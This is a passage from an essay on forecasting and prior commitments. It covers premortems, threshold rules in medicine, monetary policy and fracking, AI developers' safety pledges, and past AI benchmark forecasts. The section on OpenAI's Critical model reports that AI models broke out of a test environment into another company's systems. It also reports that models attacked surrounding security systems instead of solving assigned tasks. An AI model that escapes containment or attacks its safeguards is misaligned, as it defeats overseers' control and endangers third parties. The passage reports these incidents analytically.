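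The increase was small compared with the overconfidence people started with, and the participants were answering quick questions online. A forecaster who spends a week on a question about AI might react differently. Hu and Simmons measured confidence before anyone knew the outcomes, so their work doesn't show whether people who give distributions are slower to admit a mistake later.

A distribution can still give other people a better record to check. If the forecaster who predicted a company-running agent had given 80% to 2027 or earlier, 5% to 2028 and 15% to later or never, readers could see that she had thought success in 2028 unlikely. They would then have good reason to reject her claim that only the timing was off.

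### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether recording a forecast changes its author's mind, researchers would have to decide at random who keeps a record, then question everyone after the outcome. But they can measure a shift in memory only if they have the original forecast, and asking for it creates a record. They could ask participants for a probability in a confidential survey, then assign them at random to do nothing more, write the forecast and their reasons in a private diary, or publish it under their names. Another group would skip the initial survey, to show whether answering it has an effect of its own.

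Once the outcome was known, the researchers would ask people to recall their probabilities without looking them up, to say how expected the outcome was, and to give a probability for a similar event the following year. Suppose everyone had given an event a 30% chance and it happened. If people who had only answered the survey remembered 42%, and those with diaries remembered 33%, keeping a diary would have prevented most of the shift in memory. Suppose also that those who published remembered 31% but still gave the next such event a 30% chance, while everyone else had moved to 45%. Publishing would then have kept their memories accurate but made them slower to learn.

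After that, people with diaries or published forecasts would reread them, and everyone would explain why the event had or hadn't happened. Assistants who did not know which group each person was in would count how often people used the defences on Tetlock's list, and how often those whose forecasts had succeeded admitted they had nearly been wrong.

The researchers should also ask people to recall forecasts that are still open. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues found that people misremembered their estimates after learning the true values only of other things in the same field. A person following AI news might similarly misremember a forecast before its deadline.

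Such a study would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if keeping a record halved a memory shift of 0.36 standard deviations. Researchers would also need to ask many questions on different subjects, because one year of fast AI progress could resolve most questions about AI in the same direction. They would have to follow up with people who stopped replying, since those whose forecasts had failed might be the least willing to discuss them.

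## What premortems do and do not do

Hu and Simmons found that asking people to spread probabilities over every outcome usually made them more confident. Planners use premortems hoping to make people less confident. Unlike preregistration, a premortem doesn't need to leave a record, because a team could throw away its notes afterwards and keep most of the benefit.

### Klein's procedure

The usual instructions come from *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a short article by the psychologist who devised the exercise. The team first hears the plan, and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of tact. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until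 the list is complete. After the session, the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein thinks projects fail partly because people are reluctant to voice doubts. In one of his examples, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that military software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. Asking for comments may not bring out such doubts. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein asked for questions or comments about the agenda and nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed something odd about the order of events.

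People may also fail to think of the problems at all. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard the rest. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied what people thought about while predicting when they would finish a task, and found that only 3% of the thoughts concerned possible obstacles. In a premortem, people have to think about obstacles because that is all they are asked to write down.

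Only one step of a premortem needs a record, and that step is optional. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on a longer version that Klein published in 2003, tells teams to take out their list every three or four months to help them notice problems as they emerge. Nobody uses the list to judge what a team member believed at the start.

### More reasons or better reasons

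In a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study varied whether people explained an event as past or future, and whether it was certain or only possible. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cites the study for his claim that people who treat a future event as if it were already over become 30% better at working out its true causes. This figure has become the standard argument for premortems, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not show such an improvement.

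The 1989 result doesn't establish whether people find more real weaknesses when they are told that a project has failed or only list more far-fetched reasons. Suppose people who are asked why a project might fail list ten reasons, six of which are real weaknesses, while people who are told that it has failed list thirteen. The second group has found 50% more real weaknesses if the three extra reasons are all real, but if they are all far-fetched, it has found no more and just has a longer list to sort through.

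Researchers can count correct reasons only if they know what actually went wrong. Gallop and colleagues came closest to counting them in a 2016 experiment that Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts judged the results blind and found that the premortem teams had identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at naming the unexpected problems that the project had run into. This is the best evidence that premortems produce correct reasons, though the experiment had at most 25 teams, all working on the same case.

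It is less clear that people have to imagine a failure that has already happened. In an experiment for a 2017 master's thesis, 72 people evaluated a plan either with a premortem or by considering the worst case, and the number of reasons they gave did not differ significantly between the two methods. In another experiment for the thesis, with 82 people, participants gave more reasons with the premortem.

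### Less confidence, but not much more action

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), a conference paper, reports an experiment in which 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions, one of which was a premortem. According to Collins, the premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group when the students went on to suggest solutions. That recovery may be reasonable for planners, who can fix the problems they find, but a forecaster watching AI companies from outside can't fix the problems she lists, so she has no such reason to regain confidence.

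A poster, *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott), compared imagined failure with imagined success. In the first experiment, 53 students saw a plan for changing passwords after a suspected security breach. Confidence fell most among those who imagined that the plan had failed, and only they differed from a control group that did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the exercise alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups. This is mildly encouraging for forecasters who work alone, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

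*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), also a poster, reports much larger studies. Its three preregistered studies and a pilot had 2,345 participants in total, who made predictions about basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. For the premortem, some participants imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success.

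However, some of the lost confidence may come from being told how the story ends, rather than from noticing a weakness people had missed. Fischhoff's students found false endings more likely once they had read them, and the leader of a premortem also supplies a false ending. None of these studies tried to separate these two effects.

In Gandhi and colleagues' studies, participants who had done a premortem were no more likely than others to take the opportunity to improve their results, for instance by doing research or updating their prediction. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. Tetlock's experts also used outside shocks and bad luck as excuses for failed forecasts, so a premortem might supply such excuses in advance.

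Teams working on real projects don't always act on the risks they identify in a premortem. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that ran premortems early in a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, but surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

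The master's thesis has a more favourable result. In its first experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with tight time limits, using a premortem for half and a standard military planning process for the rest. They committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation (usually, sticking to an approach that isn't working) with the premortem, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. A short exercise may be easier to replan than a year's work, and the cadets could act on their ideas at once. Veinott supervised the thesis and co-wrote the flu, password and game studies, so much of the favourable evidence comes from one group of researchers.

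None of these studies reports asking people, after they learned the outcome, what they had expected, so it is unknown whether premortems reduce hindsight bias.

### Is lower confidence better calibration?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) recommends premortems as a way to improve calibration. It describes a team that is 90% sure of success, finds ten serious risks and lowers its estimate to 70%. But it offers no test of whether such teams succeed about 70% of the time. It treats preregistering forecasts as a separate tool for checking people's judgment afterwards.

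Most people do seem to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 2,000 national security officials, mostly about current facts. When the officials said 90%, they were right only 58% of the time, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain throughout. If forecasters resemble these officials, almost anything that lowers their confidence will help. Two minutes of training also reduced the officials' overconfidence. The researchers could check this by comparing confidence with the right answers, which the premortem studies mostly did not do.

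However, the same article cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. The Behavioural Insights Team mentions another study in which calibration training made underconfident analysts even less confident on some tasks.

Suppose a forecaster lowers all her 80% forecasts to 65% after a premortem. If only half the events happen, her average Brier score improves from 0.34 to 0.27. If 80% of them happen, it worsens from 0.16 to 0.18. The change improves her score only if fewer than 72.5% of the events happen, and she can't learn from the premortem whether that is the case.

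Correcting a general bias also doesn't show people which of their forecasts are wrong. Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses, and when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. The students' best guesses tended to be too early. Their worst-case dates were about as likely to be too late as too early, but no closer to the actual dates on average.

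The effect of a premortem also depends on which failure the forecaster imagines, and she should imagine the outcome she thought less likely. If she gives a milestone an 80% chance, she should imagine that it did not happen. But the mathematician who gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 should have imagined that it succeeded, and explaining that success might have raised her estimate. Forecasters who always imagined AI falling short would push all their forecasts towards slow progress.

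### A premortem on an AI forecast

The following example is an illustration, not a tested method. Return to the forecaster who gives an 80% chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI agent will have run a small company for a year without human help. Suppose she files this in October 2026. She then imagines that it is January 2028 and no agent has managed it, and writes down why:

- No agent started early enough.
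- Agents started, but people kept having to step in, for example to satisfy a bank.
- A developer withdrew its agents after a safety incident.
- An agent succeeded, but the company's owner kept it secret.
- She had based her forecast on demonstrations that lasted only a few weeks.

The last cause is a mistake in her own reasoning, which she might have left out because people tend to blame outside events. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommend premortems for national security policy, have participants judge which of their imagined causes are at all likely. She does this and judges the first two most likely.

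The first contains a deadline she had overlooked. For an agent to complete a full year in charge by December 31, 2027, it must start by January 1, 2027, less than three months away. She thinks there is a 60% chance that some company will put an agent in charge by then and, if one does, a 50% chance that at least one such agent will last the year without help. Multiplying the two gives 30%. She files this as a new forecast and leaves the 80% on record.

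To watch for the second cause, she adds a check halfway through the year. She gives a 65% chance that, if any agents start in time, at least one will still be running without help on July 1. An agent has to pass this check to last the year, so her probability after a pass should be 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77%.

| Date | Cause it tests | Observable sign | Her forecast if she sees it | Her forecast if she doesn't |
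|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | No agent started early enough | A company confirms that an agent is in charge | 50% | About 0% |
| July 1, 2027 | People kept having to step in | At least one of these agents has had no human help since January 1 | About 77% | About 0% |

Her numbers are guesses, but other people can check whether she sticks to them. If no agent passes the July check and she still says 50%, she will have to explain what she has learned that outweighs that result.

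The list of causes could do harm if she filed it without the dates and probabilities. Having recorded an 80% chance of success and five explanations for failure, she could claim to have foreseen whatever happened.

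## Do thresholds set in advance hold when they are reached?

The forecaster who scheduled checks for January and July 2027 has promised only to revise her estimate, while someone who sets a threshold promises to act, or to hold back, once a measurement reaches a stated value. Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments depends on developers keeping the second kind of promise.

Smokers, medical researchers, central bankers and regulators have all made promises tied to thresholds set in advance. The results vary, and it helps to know in each case who set the threshold, who took the measurement and who could waive the rule.

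### A deposit that smokers could lose

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a commitment backed by money by offering a randomly chosen group of smokers a savings account called CARES. Those who opened an account deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed.

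Only 11% of the smokers who got the offer accepted it, but the whole group that got the offer was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. The difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, after the deposits had been settled. Because the offer was assigned at random and the comparison includes the 89% who declined it, the effect can't be due to determined smokers signing up. If the offer helped only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points on average (3 ÷ 0.11). Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which sells commitment contracts online, and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

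The smoker chose whether to sign up. After that, the outcome depended on a urine test, and nobody could make an exception for a stressful month.

The low uptake matters as much as the effect. Many of the smokers who declined may have expected to fail. An AI developer would have the same reason to refuse, or to choose a stake too small to influence it. Suppose a developer would forfeit $50 million by breaking a promise, but keeping it would mean a two-month delay to a model that would earn $300 million a month. The developer would still be $550 million better off breaking the promise.

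### Stopping rules in medical trials

Medical researchers need a threshold whenever they look at a trial's results before it ends. If a treatment clearly works, continuing the trial denies it to the control group. But researchers who stop at the first good result will often mistake chance for a real effect. If they test an ineffective treatment at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, they have about an 8% chance of a false positive, because they have two opportunities to get one.

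The remedy is to fix stopping boundaries before the trial begins. Lakens explains in *Sequential Analysis* that researchers who plan to look at the data twice need two critical values, chosen together to keep the overall false-positive rate at the level they want. Stata, a statistics program, defaults to two evenly spaced looks, with boundaries of a type that O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979.

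At each look, researchers calculate a Z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. In a trial with a single look, a Z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For two looks, O'Brien and Fleming's method sets the threshold at about 1.98 for the second look and √2 times that, or about 2.80, for the first, when only half the data are in.

| Look | Share of the data | Z-score needed | Equivalent p-value |
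|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | Half | 1.98 × √2 = 2.80 | About 0.005 |
| Final | All | 1.98 | About 0.048 |

If the treatment group is ahead at the interim look with p = 0.03, the sponsor might want to announce a success, but the trial continues because 0.03 is well above the interim threshold of 0.005. Because the interim test is so strict, the final test only has to be slightly stricter than usual.

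In large trials, an independent committee usually sees the interim results while the people running the trial do not. Its members, who should have nothing to gain from either result, recommend whether to stop the trial. They use judgment and may advise continuing past a preset stopping boundary, for instance to learn more about side effects.

Some trial designs allow for this judgment in advance. A futility boundary marks the point at which a treatment has so little chance of succeeding that researchers might as well stop the trial. If the boundary is nonbinding, the committee can continue past it without raising the false-positive rate above the planned level, because statisticians set the boundary for declaring the treatment effective on the assumption that the committee might do so.

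Unlike a drug company, an AI developer would usually prefer its test results not to cross the threshold, so its temptation runs in the opposite direction. Suppose a model is right at a danger threshold, so that each run of a test has an even chance of scoring below it. A developer that runs the test up to three times, stopping at the first safe score, will get one 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). To prevent this, the developer would have to commit beforehand to a number of runs and a way of combining the scores.

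### The Bank of England's 7%

On August 7, 2013, the Bank of England announced that its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, did not intend to raise its main rate above 0.5% until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, set this out in a public letter. The committee wanted people to know that borrowing would stay cheap while the economy recovered.

The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) list three "knockouts", any of which would end the promise. One applied if the MPC thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5%, half a point above its target, in 18 to 24 months. The others concerned the public's expectations of inflation and the stability of the financial system. A knockout would not force the MPC to act. The Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of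 monetary policy* (2013) states that there is "no presumption" that one would lead to an immediate rise in interest rates.

Carney wrote in a letter, reproduced in Business Insider's *LIVE* (2013), that the interest rate would not rise automatically when unemployment reached 7%, and that 7% was not a target for unemployment. It was only the earliest point at which the MPC would consider a rise, unless a knockout applied.

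Unemployment was 7.8% in the three months to May 2013. City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* put the gap between that and the 7% threshold at about 750,000 jobs. But unemployment fell much faster than the Bank had forecast, and by November almost all respondents to a Reuters survey expected the MPC to lower its unemployment forecast (Bank of England, 2013). In February 2014, with unemployment just above 7%, the MPC replaced the threshold with vaguer guidance about spare capacity in the economy. Unemployment dropped below 7% that spring, about two years earlier than forecast, and the MPC kept interest rates at 0.5% for the rest of the year.

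The MPC therefore kept its promise, which was only not to raise the rate before unemployment fell to 7%, but the forecast behind the promise was wrong. The MPC had used unemployment as a rough guide to how close the economy was to overheating, and jobs came back quickly without much pressure on prices. Raising rates at 7% would therefore have served the original purpose badly. Still, a company that had planned its borrowing around the 7% figure could have relied on it for only about six months.

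The MPC could not choose a more convenient measurement, because the Office for National Statistics ran the unemployment survey. Outsiders could also track the Bank's conditions. For example, the OBR, the government's independent forecaster, compared them with its own forecast in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013).

### Fracking and small earthquakes

Fracking companies inject fluid into rock at high pressure to release gas, which can set off small earthquakes. In 2012 the UK government introduced a "traffic light system" under which a company had to stop injecting if an earthquake exceeded magnitude 0.5.

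The Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road update* describes how this worked at a site in Lancashire run by the company Cuadrilla. After a magnitude 0.9 tremor on December 14, 2018, Cuadrilla suspended injection for at least 18 hours, reduced the pressure in the well and kept monitoring. The Oil and Gas Authority (OGA), which regulated the work, compared the tremor with the plan it had approved.

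Oil & Gas Journal's *Moratorium hits UK hydraulic fracturing* (2019) reports that the government's advocate for shale gas resigned in April 2019 over "ridiculously low" thresholds for fracking. The government did not raise them. A page by Latham, a member of Parliament, relays an assurance that there were no plans to review the system.

On August 26, 2019, a tremor of magnitude 2.9 struck near the site. Ground movement increases tenfold with each whole number on the scale, so this tremor moved the ground about 250 times as much as one at the 0.5 limit would. According to Resilience, the British Geological Survey said that several thousand people felt it and several hundred reported damage to their homes. The Oil and Gas Authority suspended fracking within hours. In *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road suspended*, it said it would consider whether the company's plan was still good enough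 to manage the risk.

It then reported that nobody could accurately predict how likely or how strong such tremors would be. On November 2 the government announced a moratorium on fracking in England until there was "compelling new evidence". Civil Service World's *Government halts support for fracking* quotes the minister as saying she could not rule out further unacceptable effects on local people.

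The UK's threshold for pausing fracking after small tremors survived pressure to weaken it, and the government later replaced it with a stricter rule, a moratorium. The original system was based on the assumption that these pauses would keep larger tremors under control, and the August tremor was evidence against that. However, the threshold was fairly easy to keep, because each pause could be as short as 18 hours and the country had only one active shale gas site. The UK government's *Government ends support for fracking* states that even the moratorium would not affect the energy supply.

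### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the protections the company would need at each level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. That commitment remained through version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025.

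PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original condition, under which Anthropic would temporarily stop training stronger systems if its progress in AI "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The condition mentions only Anthropic's own progress and protections.

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed this pledge, so Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* contrasts the old "binary trigger" with a more flexible approach, and quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with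 provision for external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world more dangerous. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as the product of two years' experience and promised more openness about its decisions.

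The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now consider developers' safety promises worthless, and ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

Anthropic may be right about its rivals, and a pause could do harm if a careless developer would take the lead as soon as a careful one stopped. But competition also increases what a developer loses by pausing, so a pledge that lapses because of competition will tend to lapse when the developer most wants to be free of it. The new condition also limits how long a pause could last. If a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival keeps working at the same speed, a four-month pause would erase the lead, and the lead would stop being "significant" before then.

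When Anthropic removed the old condition, it had not announced meeting it, so the pledge was never publicly tested. The company has kept revising the policy and lists three more versions that took effect between April 2 and May 26, 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing exactly what changed. Readers still have to check the date of any promise they want to rely on.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

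OpenAI's thresholds have been tested. OpenAI called its rules "a living document" in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A later version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applied to Astra, a model OpenAI developed in 2026. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general instruction.

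OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

In July 2026, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

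OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time and restarted on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated Astra its first Critical model and judged its protections good enough for release. It began releasing the model on September 3.

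| What OpenAI wrote in April 2025 | What it reported in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| It would "halt further development" until it had "specified" safeguards and security standards for Critical models | It paused some training and some work on Astra, and continued other work under stricter controls |
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | It still planned to revise the framework on August 18, and judged Astra by the 2025 definition on September 1 |
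| Critical models need protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development | It described new protections and said they met this standard for release |
| It might relax its protections if a rival released a comparable model without them, but would say so publicly | It did not mention using this exception |

OpenAI did not report halting all development of Astra, but it is debatable whether the 2025 wording required that. On August 7, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical. For a model that is forecast to reach that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution", and OpenAI can argue that its partial pauses met that standard. By the time it gave Astra the Critical label, it believed the safeguards were ready. A weakness of this arrangement is that it gives a developer a reason to remain unsure whether a model is Critical, because work may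 continue in the meantime.

The halt was also supposed to last only until OpenAI had specified its standards for Critical models. *Path to Astra* has a section on requirements for such models, for example that safeguards "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing certain attacks. This could count as a specification, or it could be seen as a list of goals that doesn't say how much protection is enough. The 2025 framework has an appendix of illustrative safeguards, and the August and September posts describe specific measures such as isolated test environments, but none of them labels a set of measures as the Critical standard.

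OpenAI seems not to have updated the framework in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting it. OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the document first, so this looks like a failed forecast rather than a broken promise. The delay matters because the 2025 version left the Critical standards for later.

It is also hard to say how much the threshold itself slowed OpenAI. *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. But the August 7 finding led OpenAI to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and OpenAI says this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, OpenAI paused "much of its model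 development", which is broader than the pause OpenAI described.

OpenAI cited its own tests to support its decision to release Astra. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added other protections and restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

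These are large improvements, but the framework does not specify what refusal rate would be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the published results whether Astra passed.

Since then OpenAI has released another Critical model and held one back. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A Critical rating has led OpenAI to add protections and restrict access more often than to stop development.

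### Who could set the rule aside

| Threshold | Who set it | Who measured | Who could waive it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking deposit | Researchers wrote the terms; smokers chose to accept | Researchers, with a urine test | Nobody | 11% signed up, and the pass rate rose by 3 points among everyone offered an account |
| Trial stopping boundary | The trial's designers | Usually an independent committee | The committee could advise a departure; the sponsor usually decided | Two looks keep the false-positive rate at 5% if researchers follow the plan |
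| 7% unemployment | The MPC | Office for National Statistics | The MPC | No early rate rise; the MPC replaced the threshold after six months |
| Magnitude 0.5 tremor | UK government | The operator and outside seismologists | UK government | Work paused after tremors, then a moratorium in 2019 |
| Anthropic's pause | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
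| OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI | OpenAI, with expert assessments | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee | Partial pauses, then a Critical rating and a restricted release |

In the two AI cases, the company that would lose money by keeping the promise also set the threshold, took the measurements and could change the rule. The smoker and the fracking company could not change theirs. The MPC could, but it had no product to sell and did not control the unemployment figures. Six cases chosen as illustrations can't show that these differences explain the results, especially as the stakes also varied widely. An 18-hour pause in drilling is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a leading AI model.

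### When a revision is learning

A good reason for changing a threshold usually concerns the threshold's purpose. The British government wanted to protect people from tremors, but learned that pausing after small ones did not reliably prevent large ones. The MPC wanted to keep borrowing cheap until the economy had recovered, and unemployment turned out to be a poor guide to when that would be. In both cases, someone who didn't know how burdensome the old rule was could still have seen why it needed changing.

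Anthropic's reasons are harder to classify. Its view that pausing alone would put careless developers in charge concerns safety, which is the purpose of the pledge. But losing ground to competitors is also a drawback of keeping the pledge, and Anthropic didn't claim to have found that unprotected models were less dangerous than it had thought. To show that it had learned something, it could say what evidence about its rivals had changed since 2023 and what evidence would lead it to restore the pledge.

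It helps to state in the promise which developments would justify relaxing it, as OpenAI does in its exception for rivals. Before using the exception, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must also judge that relaxing its own protections would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI still makes the judgment, but an outsider could check whether it had announced the change and given its evidence.

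Developers also need to correct faulty tests, but they can easily do this one-sidedly, by looking for errors only among the tasks a model solved. Removing those tasks lowers the score, which gives the developer a reason not to act. Suppose a developer promises to add protections if a model solves at least 20% of 100 hacking tasks, and the model solves 24. The developer then finds that the answers to ten tasks had leaked onto the internet, and that the model had solved nine of those. Removing the leaked tasks is legitimate, and it lowers the score to 15 out of 90, or 16.7%, which is below the threshold. But if the developer also checked the tasks that the model failed, it might find 15 that were impossible because of errors in the test. Removing those as well gives 15 out of 75, which is exactly 20%, so the developer would have to add the protections.

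OpenAI had a chance to avoid rating Astra as Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI could have discounted the result because it worried that some of the material was in the model's training data. It instead built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws, had experts test Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and concluded that the model was Critical. This is evidence that OpenAI did not skew its measurements to avoid the label, but it does not show whether the protections were good enough.

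The rewritten framework will be harder to judge. If OpenAI replaces "halt further development" with permission to continue under specified safeguards, the new rule will resemble what the company did with Astra. OpenAI may have learned from Astra that careful development is possible above the Critical level, or it may be changing the rule to fit a decision it had already made. If it had written down before August 2026 what evidence would justify continuing, readers could now compare those criteria with the evidence it found.

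## What recorded AI forecasts have shown

OpenAI published no such criteria for Astra, but other people have recorded dated, numerical forecasts about AI. Enough of those dates have passed that we can compare the forecasts with what happened and ask whether the forecasters changed their minds.

### Benchmark contests before 2025

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, competing for $5,000 per benchmark. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests, and another, MMLU, of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

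| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance. If those ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5%.

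The forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and were slightly unlucky with the timing. On the day the question closed, a model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. A day earlier, their forecast would have been too high. But they had expected a score of 52% in 2025, so either way, progress came about three years sooner than they expected.

In 2021, Steinhardt wrote that he was surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. That written remark made it hard for him to later misremember himself as having expected fast progress. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have guessed even lower, but they hadn't recorded their forecasts, so he had little evidence beyond conversations.

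In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for the following June, with his reasons. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell well inside his ranges. The best MATH score was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance that it would be lower. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, and he had given a 66% chance that it would be lower. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in July 2022. They repeated a mistake that was already public and that Steinhardt, who had studied it, avoided, though only on two questions.

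Because Steinhardt had recorded his reasons, he could also check whether he had been right by luck. He had listed several ways in which MATH scores might rise, and most of them happened. But he had forgotten that developers would train newer models on more data as well as making them larger.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a bigger exercise held the same year, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on general questions) forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. If we treat this as a yes-or-no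 question, their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50%.

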